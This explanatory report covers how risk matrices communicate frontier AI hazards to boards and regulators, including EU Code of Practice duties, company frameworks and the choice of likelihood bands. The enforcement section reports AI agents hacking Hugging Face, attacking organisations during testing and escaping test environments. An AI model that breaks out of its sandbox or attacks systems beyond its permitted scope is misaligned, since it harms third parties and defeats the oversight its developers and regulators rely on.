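# Qualitative risk matrices for communicating AI hazards to boards and regulators

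## What a risk matrix is and what it is for

A risk matrix is a table for rating hazards. Each row stands for a range of likelihood and each column for a degree of harm, and a hazard goes into the square where its row and column meet. The colour of the square, usually green, yellow or red, gives the rating. Safety engineers have used such tables for decades to decide which hazards to deal with first. With frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, many of the people who have to act on the rating are company directors or regulators who had no part in making it.

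### The parts of the table

A hazard is a source of possible harm. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) treats fuel as a hazard only when it is in a place where nobody wants it. Likewise, an AI hazard needs to be described as a specific scenario, such as "an AI agent breaks into another company's systems within twelve months", because a person can attach a probability to that but cannot rate "a very capable model". The likelihood is the probability that the scenario occurs over a stated period, and the severity (also called "impact" or "consequence") is the size of the harm if it does.

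Likelihood and severity both run along continuous scales. The designer of a matrix cuts each scale into a few named bands, and one likelihood band combined with one severity band makes a cell. NZTA's *Risk matrix*, a worked example from New Zealand's transport agency, has five bands on each axis and therefore twenty-five cells:

| Likelihood | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Moderate (3) | Major (4) | Catastrophic (5) |
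|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (5) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Likely (4) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Possible (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Unlikely (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rare (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The number in each cell is the row's number times the column's. If a team judges an accident "possible" and its severity "major", the score is 3 × 4 = 12. Scores from 20 to 25 count as extreme risk.

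This layout is close to universal in some fields. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a survey of the matrices used by 160 English hospitals. A hundred replied, and 99 of them used a five-by-five grid with multiplied scores. But those 99 assigned colours to the scores differently, so they had 28 different matrices between them.

The colours have conventional meanings in workplace safety. An organisation can generally tolerate a green risk but not a red one. The team should make a yellow risk as low as reasonably practicable before anyone decides whether to tolerate it. Jensen and colleagues add that it is good practice to treat the colours as guidance for a decision, even where the company's manual states them as rules.

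A risk matrix is based on expected loss, which is the likelihood of an event multiplied by the average loss if it occurs. The rows and columns roughly show those two factors.

The least likely hazard can also be the most severe, as three invented examples show. Each covers the next twelve months and assumes that safeguards are in place. In hazard A, an AI agent breaks into another company's systems (likelihood 30%, severity $20 million). In hazard B, an AI-assisted cyberattack disables critical infrastructure (4%, $3 billion). In hazard C, an AI-assisted biological attack takes place (0.3%, $2 trillion). The expected losses are $6 million, $120 million and $6 billion, so the least likely hazard has a thousand times the expected loss of the most likely.

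Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and it can sit several cells away from the initial risk on the matrix. In the procedure that Jensen and colleagues describe, a team first rates the hazard without any safeguards, then rates it again after adding each one. The series of ratings also serves as a record that the organisation took reasonable care. The same hazard can correctly be rated red before safeguards and yellow after them, so a director who sees only one rating needs to know which it is.

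### Words, numbers, or one of each

A qualitative matrix defines its bands only in words. "Remote" might mean "unlikely, but possible", and the reader has to supply the probability. In a quantitative matrix, both axes have numerical ranges, so a cell might cover likelihoods from 1% to 10% and losses from $100 million to $1 billion. If only one axis has numerical ranges, the matrix is semi-quantitative.

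Real matrices often combine numbers with verbal definitions. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current version of the standard engineers know as MIL-STD-882, defines severity bands partly by financial loss. "Catastrophic" begins at $10 million, "critical" at $1 million and "marginal" at $100,000. A death also puts a hazard in the catastrophic band, whatever the financial loss. The likelihood bands have verbal definitions, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" for "occasional". The Department prefers data on actual rates but allows the verbal definitions where a programme has no such data, so one programme may have numbers on both axes and another only on severity.

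Jensen and colleagues use "semi-quantitative" in another sense, for any matrix whose bands carry order numbers, as the rows and columns in the New Zealand table do. Order numbers only rank the bands, though they look like measurements. If the bands have only verbal definitions, a score of 12 need not be twice the risk of a score of 6. Nobody has stated how much more probable "likely" is than "unlikely", and multiplying two rankings doesn't supply that information.

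AI developers can use a matrix in words or in numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the examples in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI include one in words ("unlikely" by "high") and one in percentages and euros. Numbers can be hard to justify because some harms, such as discrimination, are difficult to measure, and others, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant record of past events. The paper also warns that numerical scores can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Words avoid this problem, but readers can't tell what likelihood or severity the assessor meant by them.

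### Where the matrix came from

American military engineers developed the matrix gradually, over successive editions of a standard that McAllister and Turner trace in *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E*. The first edition, in 1969, had levels of hazard but no matrix. The 1977 edition, 882A, added likelihood levels in words, from "frequent" to "impossible", but still had no table that crossed them with severity. Qualitative matrices appeared in an appendix to 882B in 1984, and 882C added quantitative likelihood bands in 1993.

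The preference for words over numbers had a practical origin. In the 1977 edition, the Department of Defense observed that engineers generally can't assign a numerical probability to a hazard early in a system's design. It advised that severity alone would usually be enough at that stage, because the first aim was to eliminate the hazard through design. Likelihood would later help set the order in which to fix the hazards that remained. Frontier AI developers are often in a similar position, with a new model and little or no record of accidents from it.

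Not all of the numbers added later came from analysis. In 882C's example, "frequent" meant a probability above one in ten and "improbable" one below one in a million. McAllister, who worked for the US Air Force, and Turner, of the arms manufacturer Raytheon, recall that the one-in-a-million figure came from the munitions field and appealed because it seemed unapproachable. They say the numbers were "done by committee (like a camel)". By 2012 the matrix had moved from the appendix into the mandatory part of the standard. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is the 2012 edition with a later amendment.

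Civilian organisations mostly encountered the matrix through the joint Australian and New Zealand standard 4360. It first appeared as Standards Australia's *Risk management* (1995), a generic guide for any public, private or community enterprise. The 1999 edition included a five-by-five qualitative matrix in an appendix. According to SHP, a British magazine for safety practitioners, many users copied this table without asking whether it suited their circumstances, and few considered any other technique. The standards committee moved the matrix to a handbook in 2004.

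The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) then set up a working group in 2005 to write an international standard. According to ISHN, an American trade magazine on industrial safety, the group based its work on the 2004 edition of 4360 and published ISO 31000 in 2009. ISO 31000 covers the general process of managing risk. Its companion, IEC's *Risk management* (IEC 31010), is a catalogue of assessment techniques, including the matrix. A company can therefore tell its board that it follows ISO 31000 without telling it anything about the bands in its risk matrix.

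Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, mainly criticises the matrix's mathematics, but also credits standards such as 882C and 4360 with spreading its use to fields as different as terrorism analysis and highway construction. ioMosaic, a safety consultancy, observes that most organisations lack the tools, experience and resources to quantify risk, so they turn to ranking tools. Jensen and colleagues point out that assessors who choose among five rows needn't understand the underlying mathematics or spend hours arguing over a precise number that none of them could defend.

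### Discussion, ranking and communication

Organisations use the same grid for three jobs, and a matrix that does well at one may do badly at another.

One purpose of a risk matrix is to get people to discuss risk. A small team, often with very different backgrounds, has to agree on which cell a hazard belongs in. Jensen and colleagues expect the members to disagree, and the disagreement is useful because an engineer who says "unlikely" and an operator who says "likely" have to explain themselves to each other. An article in ISHN calls the flaws of the matrix self-evident but credits it with getting workplaces to discuss risk at all. The exact limits of the bands don't matter much for this purpose, since anyone in the room can ask what a colleague means.

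A matrix has to meet stricter requirements when it is used for ranking, because if its cells are in the wrong order, money goes to the wrong hazard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* presents the matrix as a screening tool for deciding which issues need treatment first and which can wait. Several authors whom Jensen and colleagues review would accept a matrix as one input to such priorities but would not let it determine them.

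Finally, assessors use a risk matrix to report their conclusions to others, which is the use that concerns boards and regulators. Jensen and colleagues describe a team that reduces a risk as far as it reasonably can, then uses its final matrix to show the organisation's decision-makers the risk that remains. The Department of Defense requires an official with the proper authority to formally accept the risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. If the risk is rated "serious" or "high", the top two of four levels, a representative of the system's users must agree first.

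The separation between rating a risk and accepting it is deliberate. A safety team usually lacks some of the information needed to decide whether to accept a risk, such as the costs and benefits of going ahead, so several authors advise against basing that decision on the matrix cell alone. But a director who decides from the finished slide sees only a word and a colour, without knowing what those in the discussion remember: which scenario they had in mind, why they settled on "unlikely" and who objected.

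### What directors and regulators decide

A board has to decide whether to release a model and how much to spend on safeguards. In ordinary safety practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the company compares the risk with criteria it set beforehand. If the risk is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards and reassesses the risk until it is acceptable and the release can proceed. For the release decision, directors mainly need to know whether the risk is above or below a limit. The spending decision is harder because they need to know how much risk a given safeguard would remove.

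A regulator decides whether the residual risk is acceptable to people outside the company and, if it isn't, whether to demand more safeguards. A board and a regulator can reasonably disagree about the same cell. In the invented hazard C, the $2 trillion in losses is far more than any company could pay. A board that counted only the company's own losses would leave out much of that total, which the public would bear.

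Most of these readers can't check the technical evidence behind the rating. It may consist of tests of what a model can do, studies of how much the model helps a would-be attacker, usage records and expert judgement. Ziosi and colleagues list combining such material into one estimate as an unsolved problem. Even outside specialists struggle to check the evidence, because they tend to miss risks if they can test only a model's outputs, and developers have security concerns about giving them deeper access. The expertise and computing power for a rigorous check are concentrated in a handful of well-resourced organisations. Studies of early audits also found that many supposedly external assessments were partly in-house, with the developer choosing the assessor, paying for the work and defining its scope.

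Directors can demand to see documents, which outside assessors cannot, but few directors are likely to be able to judge whether a study of biological misuse was sound. A regulator may employ people who could, but they would depend on the developer for access. These claims are inferred from the difficulties professional assessors have had, not from data on what directors and officials know, and some boards will have members who can make good use of the underlying reports. Directors and officials who can't must take the evidence largely on trust. They can still examine the matrix and ask which scenario the assessors rated, over what period, with which safeguards, and what each band means.

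## What regulators and boards ask for, and what AI developers report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the legal term for the large-scale harms such models could cause. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them.

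*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out safety and security duties as numbered measures. Several of these determine what a frontier AI risk matrix must contain when it is written for a European regulator.

### Estimates of probability and severity

Under Measure 3.4, a company estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. It can present the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format, and it can use words or numbers. Besides the two matrices already mentioned, one in words and one in numbers, the Code gives a one-word score as an example. Applied to hazard B, the invented cyberattack on critical infrastructure (4%, $3 billion), the three formats might look like this:

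| Format | Illustrative entry for hazard B | What a reader learns about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Score in words | "Critical" | Nothing |
| Qualitative matrix | "Unlikely" × "high" | Whatever the reader takes "unlikely" to mean |
| Quantitative matrix | 1–10% × $1–10 billion | Between one in a hundred and one in ten |

All three entries would meet the format requirement. But a company that files the single word could still face objections, because the same measure calls for estimation methods that are at least state of the art. Under the Code, the detail in a company's documents should also be proportionate to the risk, and a regulator could reasonably argue that one word isn't enough for a hazard with losses in the billions. The company could answer that the Code gives "critical" as an example of an estimate.

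Measure 3.4 does not specify the period a probability must cover. A company can satisfy the wording with a 4% chance over twelve months or over the whole time a model is in use, although these are different claims. The Code's numerical example measures harm in euros, which leaves companies to work out how to count deaths.

### Capability tiers and the decision to release

Safeguards are usually triggered by risk tiers, not by the estimate of probability and severity. A risk tier is a level, usually defined by what a model can do, at which stated safeguards or decisions become due. Under Measure 4.1, a company must define its tiers in terms of the model's capabilities and may add other criteria, including risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached yet.

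A hypothetical tier might be "the model can break into a well-defended company network without human help in a simulated exercise". Testers can run the exercise to find out whether the model has reached the tier, but the exercise doesn't measure how many people will try to use the model this way over the next year, whether the safeguards will stop them, or what the damage would be. A matrix is supposed to show those things, so a tier can't simply be entered as a likelihood or a severity.

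Companies can easily mix the two up, because the Code also asks for forecasts about tiers. A company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far, and it may give the estimate as a probability distribution. A board paper could therefore include the forecast "there is a 40% chance that we reach the next cyber tier within a year". The 40% is the probability that the company will build a model at that tier, and a director who reads it as the probability of a cyberattack could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

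When the company compares a risk with its tiers or other criteria, it must leave a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, for people getting around safeguards, and for tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure. A company could apply this to a matrix by rating a hazard in the higher band whenever the estimate is close to the boundary. If a likelihood band ended at 5% and the assessors thought their 4% estimate for hazard B could be wrong by a factor of two, they would put B in the band above.

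The company must then decide whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. A matrix is little help in judging the overall risk because it rates hazards one at a time and doesn't show their combined risk.

If the company doesn't find the risks acceptable, Measure 4.2 bars it from going ahead with development, internal use or sale of the model. It has to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

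### What the company files

Before it puts a model on the market, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, including the safety margins. The company also has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed. If outside evaluators influenced the decision, it explains how.

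Under Measure 7.3, the report must contain the estimates of probability and severity, the assumptions about how people will use the model, and the results of all relevant tests. For each of these tests, the company must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can form its own view. The company must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities, so a company that uses a matrix in effect needs two ratings for each hazard.

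A board could ask for the same material, and most of it would fit on a page behind the matrix. The conditions under which the justification fails are particularly useful to directors, who would then know in advance which news should make them ask for a new rating. For hazard C, an AI-assisted biological attack, one condition might be that somebody publishes a reliable way to bypass the model's refusals.

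Smaller companies may file less detail. Even if a company files a complete report, following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that it has complied with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

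The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's legal briefing *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received them. One set of questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring models after release.

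Later questions concerned real events that resemble hazard A, in which an AI agent breaks into another company's systems. During the summer OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had sent both companies further questions. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she confirmed that the companies had reported incidents but said the Commission lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

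*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since. To choose a likelihood band for hazard A in a risk matrix, an assessor needs to know how often agents have broken out and in how many tests they had the chance. If companies miss some of their own incidents, a rate based on the disclosed cases will be too low.

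It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who believe the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not before January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

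Whatever the lawyers decide, a matrix that covers only models on the market would leave out the attacks that have happened. Its heading should therefore state whether the ratings include testing and internal use.

Regulators still depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check test results and other claims itself. The groups are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but Virkkunen's remarks about incidents support them on this point.

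### California's approach

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

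If a developer's framework promised to delay a release when the developer estimated the probability of hazard C at more than 1% a year, the state would have something definite to check. If the framework promised a delay when the risk became "severe", without defining the word, officials would struggle to prove a breach. The law may therefore give a cautious legal department a reason to prefer vague words to numerical bands.

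### What reaches the board

Under international risk management standards, managers are accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies are accountable for supervising how they do it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford University's AI governance institute, compares such standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and finds that companies divide these jobs differently. At OpenAI, a board safety and security committee has an oversight role. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether certain safeguards are sufficient and share their plans with the board.

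Several of the companies require senior people to review risk evaluations. But their frameworks rarely describe what information those people see or how they compare it with the company's thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether directors get a matrix, test scores or a written summary.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, including some on independent checks inside the company. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The scores reflect written commitments, not actual practice, so a company may well have auditors its framework doesn't mention. A director can find out by asking who, apart from the team that built the model, has checked the rating.

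### "High", "critical" and "low"

OpenAI's framework uses capability levels called "High" and "Critical", which describe what a model can do, to decide which safeguards the model needs. Neither level includes an estimate of how likely harm is. A "Critical" model behind strong safeguards could therefore pose less residual risk than a "High" model that anyone can use without restrictions, even though "Critical" sounds more dangerous.

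This may especially confuse directors who know other risk ratings. In the US military's standard, "critical" is the second-highest severity band. The European Code offers "critical" as an example of an overall risk score, which combines probability and severity. "High" could also confuse them, because it describes severity alone in the Code's example of a qualitative matrix. A company that puts OpenAI-style levels and a matrix in the same board paper should label the levels "capability" every time they appear.

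Anthropic also uses words, but to rate risk rather than capability. In its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, it rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A director can conclude that the risk rose enough to change the word. To learn more, the director would need to know what range of probabilities Anthropic attaches to each word and what harm it means. The change in wording is consistent with a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, or from 1% to 3%.

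### A score from 1 to 64

NVIDIA, the chip maker, uses numbers. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain how its teams give each hazard a score between 1 and 64. The team awards points for five properties of the hazard:

| Property | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 (very low probability) | 4 (high probability) |
| Duration | 0.5 (transient) | 2 (permanent) |
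| Speed of onset | 0.5 (gradual) | 2 (instantaneous) |
| Detectability | 0.5 (easily detectable) | 2 (latent fault) |
| Predictability | 0.5 (localised) | 2 (random) |

NVIDIA's score is frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability). NVIDIA calls the sum of the harm's duration and speed of onset "severity", but the score leaves out the number of people hurt and the amount of money lost.

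NVIDIA's scale can rank the invented hazard A, the break-in by an AI agent, above hazard C, the biological attack, although C's expected loss is far larger. The scale has no percentages, so a team has to choose how to rate each likelihood. Suppose it rates A's 30% as "high" and C's 0.3% as "very low". Even with the maximum for everything else, C scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. If A is intermittent, rapid, hard to detect and random, it scores 4 × 2 × 3 = 24.

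Simkin and colleagues think the scores are useful for comparing risks with each other, but that the exact figure for one risk offers little insight. They don't claim the scores are precise. That is a fair answer to anyone who asks what a score of 24 means, but it doesn't help with A and C, where the comparison is wrong.

Unlike many matrices, the method records which property each safeguard changes, so a director can see what each one is for. In NVIDIA's disinformation example, blocking harmful prompts lowers the likelihood, limiting the rate of use slows the onset, and watermarks make the output easier to detect. With these safeguards, the score falls from 49 to 5. However, no combination of points in NVIDIA's table produces 49. The nearest possible scores are 48 and 64. The figure may be a placeholder, since it appears in a template, but the mismatch is a good reason to ask for the working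 behind any single-number score.

NVIDIA first puts every model in one of five categories, based on its capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it operates. The category, not the score, determines who approves a product. A frontier model goes straight into the top category, which requires a detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee. NVIDIA wasn't developing frontier models when it published the method, so the document is better evidence of how a company might score hazards than of how the leading developers do it.

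### From a test result to a cell

The main gap in the companies' frameworks is in how they connect test results to risk. In the Oxford memo, which covers the versions in force in 2025, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies mostly leave implicit how a test result translates into severity and likelihood. Companies that use several kinds of evidence also tend not to explain how they combine them.

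For hazard B, suppose testers find that a model can take control of a simulated power-grid network in three attempts out of ten. To get from that result to a 4% chance of a real attack within a year, someone has to estimate how many groups would try, how many would get past the safeguards, and how much better defended a real grid is than the simulated one. They then have to estimate how long the power would stay off and what the outage would cost. A knowledgeable director could question the judgement behind each estimate, but not if the company reports only the test result and the final decision.

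Other industries state the maximum acceptable risk in numbers. In aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or roughly once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Most AI frameworks instead describe a catastrophe to avoid. Stelling and colleagues looked for a stated maximum risk, in terms of probability and severity, and all twelve companies scored below 25%.

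The two studies aren't fully independent of each other. Several people who wrote the memo work at SaferAI, and Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of their co-authors. A reader who thinks aviation is a poor model for AI will give the low scores less weight. But the finding about missing probabilities doesn't depend much on the scoring, since anyone can check whether the frameworks include probabilities.

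Developers have a reasonable case for basing risk tiers on capability. They can test a capability before release, but nobody can observe the probability of a biological attack, so a tier that depended on that probability would be hard to settle. The European Code also requires tiers based on capability, but its signatories must estimate the probability as well.

Tiers in different fields may not be comparable either. Anthropic had one level 4 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for automated AI research. Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether levels like these stand for the same amount of risk. A designer who gave both the same colour on a chart would imply that the risks are equal, which the framework doesn't support.

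A risk rating also depends on the baseline. OpenAI considers "marginal" risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. If the chance of hazard B would be 3% without the company's model and is 4% with it, the marginal risk is one percentage point. A company could honestly report either the 4% total or the one-point increase, and the two might fall in different bands. Some developers use their competitors' models as the baseline, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could then slip across the industry, with each company adding only a little to the risk from models the others have already released. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, treats the choice of baseline as an open question in its report *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Until the industry settles it, the matrix itself needs to show directors and regulators whether a rating refers to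 total or marginal risk.

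## Defining the hazard and choosing likelihood bands

The team has to define a hazard precisely before anyone chooses a likelihood band, so that everyone estimates the probability of the same event. Two assessors could agree on every fact about hazard B, the AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and still give it different likelihoods because one counts attacks that use any developer's model and the other counts only those that use their own company's.

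### Writing the hazard statement

Companies already do part of this for ordinary cyber risks. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes how to document scenarios by their threats, vulnerabilities and assets at risk. In hazard B, the threat is an attacker with an AI model, the vulnerability might be a badly defended control system, and the asset is the electricity supply.

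Besides who acts and what they harm, the team has to state an AI hazard's period, place and baseline, whose models count, and whether safeguards are in place. A full statement of hazard B (still an invented example) might read: "In the next twelve months, anywhere in the world, criminals or a hostile state use a frontier AI model from any developer to do much of the technical work in a cyberattack that cuts off an essential service to at least 100,000 people for a day or more. Current safeguards are in place, and the probability is the total, not the increase over a baseline."

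The definition includes the phrase "much of the technical work" because almost any attacker may now use AI for something, even just to translate an email. The figure of 100,000 people lets the team check a year later whether the event happened.

Changing one field of the hazard definition at a time shows how much the likelihood band depends on the wording. The bands come from the UK's National Risk Register, where band 2 is 0.2% to 1%, band 3 is 1% to 5% and band 4 is 5% to 25%. All the likelihoods are illustrative.

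| Field | In the original statement | Changed to | Likelihood | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No change) | | | 4% | 3 |
| Period | Twelve months | Five years | 18% | 4 |
| Safeguards | In place | Absent | 15% | 4 |
| Models | Any developer's | One company's | 2% | 3 |
| Baseline | Total risk | Increase due to that company's model | 1 percentage point | 2 or 3 |
| Harm | At least a day | At least a week | 0.4% | 2 |

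The 2% estimate comes from assuming that attackers would use this company's model in half of the attacks. If half of those attackers would switch to another model if this one were unavailable, the company's model adds only one percentage point to the total. That is on the boundary between bands 2 and 3, so the designer has to specify which band includes the boundary value, for example by writing "at least 1% but less than 5%" instead of "1–5%".

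To convert a one-year probability to a five-year one, the team can use 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the one-year probability and n is the number of years. For hazard B this gives 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is safe for AI, since both the models and the safeguards change within months, so it's better to estimate the probability for a longer period directly than to extrapolate from one year.

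None of these versions of hazard B is wrong, but a company that rates one hazard over a year and another over five can't compare the two, and a regulator can't compare two companies that have filled in the fields differently. The simplest remedy is to set the period, baseline and treatment of safeguards once, at the top of the matrix, and let only the actor, harm and place vary between hazards.

### One bad case or the whole range

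The statement above covers every attack over a minimum size, from a one-day blackout to one that lasts for weeks. British officials instead write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each entry in the National Risk Register, a public list of serious risks to the country. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then rate the likelihood and severity of that version only. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, they assume that up to half the population falls ill, but acknowledge that the real share could be higher or lower.

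The main argument for this method is consistency. According to a government document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a reasonable worst case for every risk so that they don't compare the best case for some with the worst case for others. The method also suits emergency planning, because a hospital needs to know how many patients to prepare for. However, the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) makes clear that these scenarios aren't predictions of what is most likely to happen.

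For hazard B, suppose that the 4% consists of a 3.6% chance of a short outage, which costs $1 billion on average, and a 0.4% chance of an outage of a week or more, which costs $21 billion. The average loss is then $3 billion, as before. An assessor who rates the whole range enters 4% and $3 billion, an expected loss of $120 million. An assessor who rates only the long outage enters 0.4% and $21 billion, an expected loss of $84 million. The second entry is in a lower likelihood band and omits short outages, which are nine times as likely as long ones.

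The two methods are easy to mix by accident. If one person estimates the chance of any attack and another estimates the damage from the worst attack, the matrix will show 4% and $21 billion, and the expected loss will be $840 million, seven times too high. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring each likelihood to refer to an outcome of a specific severity. Its method, which adapts techniques from nuclear power and aerospace, lets a team enter several pairs of likelihood and severity for one scenario. Hazard B would then have one entry for short outages and another for long ones.

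The word "reasonable" is a bigger difficulty for frontier AI. Somebody has to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include, and for hazard C, the biological attack, most of the $2 trillion average could come from those extremes. A team that excluded them would present a much milder hazard, and the directors would have no sign that anything was missing.

The Covid inquiry's first report criticised the UK government's reliance on one scenario per risk. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) promised a review of how to give variations and additional scenarios more prominence. The 2026 register still uses reasonable worst cases.

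The whole range is the better choice for a board deciding how much to spend on safeguards. The worst case alone would leave out the short outages, which account for $36 million of hazard B's $120 million expected loss, so a safeguard that prevented only those outages would appear worthless. A regulator worried mainly about catastrophe may prefer the worst case. A matrix can serve both if it gives the worst case its own entry, with its own likelihood, and labels it as part of the larger hazard.

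### Splitting a hazard lowers its rating

Splitting a hazard into separate entries can make it look less likely than it is. Suppose a company divides hazard B, which is in band 3 as a single entry, into equally likely attacks on electricity, water, hospitals, telephone networks and transport. Ignoring the small chance of two attacks in the same year, each entry has a likelihood of 0.8% and falls into band 2. If the company then divides each entry equally among five types of attacker, it has 25 entries at 0.16%, all in the lowest band, although the overall likelihood of an attack has not changed.

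A company can split a hazard this way without intending to mislead anyone. Specialists tend to think about their own part of a problem, and a detailed list looks more thorough than a short one. Some splitting is also unavoidable. Ziosi and colleagues observe that a frontier AI risk may involve a family of interacting scenarios rather than a single dominant one, and they regard how to express such a family in a single measure as an open question.

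The UK register has a sensible rule for when to split a risk. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials add a scenario only if its effects would be substantially different or it would need significantly different planning. Flooding therefore has three entries, for the coast, rivers and surface water. The register's 2026 edition has 95 entries, eight of which are linked scenarios of other risks.

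Merging hazards creates the reverse problem. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office grouped some sensitive risks to protect secret information and placed each group at the average of its members' scores. Averaging is a reasonable way to hide details, but it doesn't show how likely it is that at least one of the grouped risks will occur. If five independent hazards each have a 0.8% chance of occurring, their average is 0.8%, but the chance of at least one occurring is about 4%.

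A designer can guard against both errors by showing the parent hazard with its total likelihood and listing its parts underneath. Many small risks can also add up across a whole matrix, but rewriting one entry can't fix that.

### What "unlikely" means to different readers

Once the hazard is defined, the team can choose its likelihood bands. If the bands are described only in words, readers may interpret them very differently. The best-known warning about this comes from *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent. In 1951 his office told the US government that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent said he personally put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, whose colleagues had also assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked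 the members of the board that had approved the wording, and found that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely, with odds ranging from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

Psychologists have since tested this more systematically with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a numerical range to each of its probability terms. "Very likely" means more than 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" less than 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range in the sentence itself.

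The volunteers gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. They did this even when they had access to the table. Their answers also varied widely, partly depending on what they already believed about climate change.

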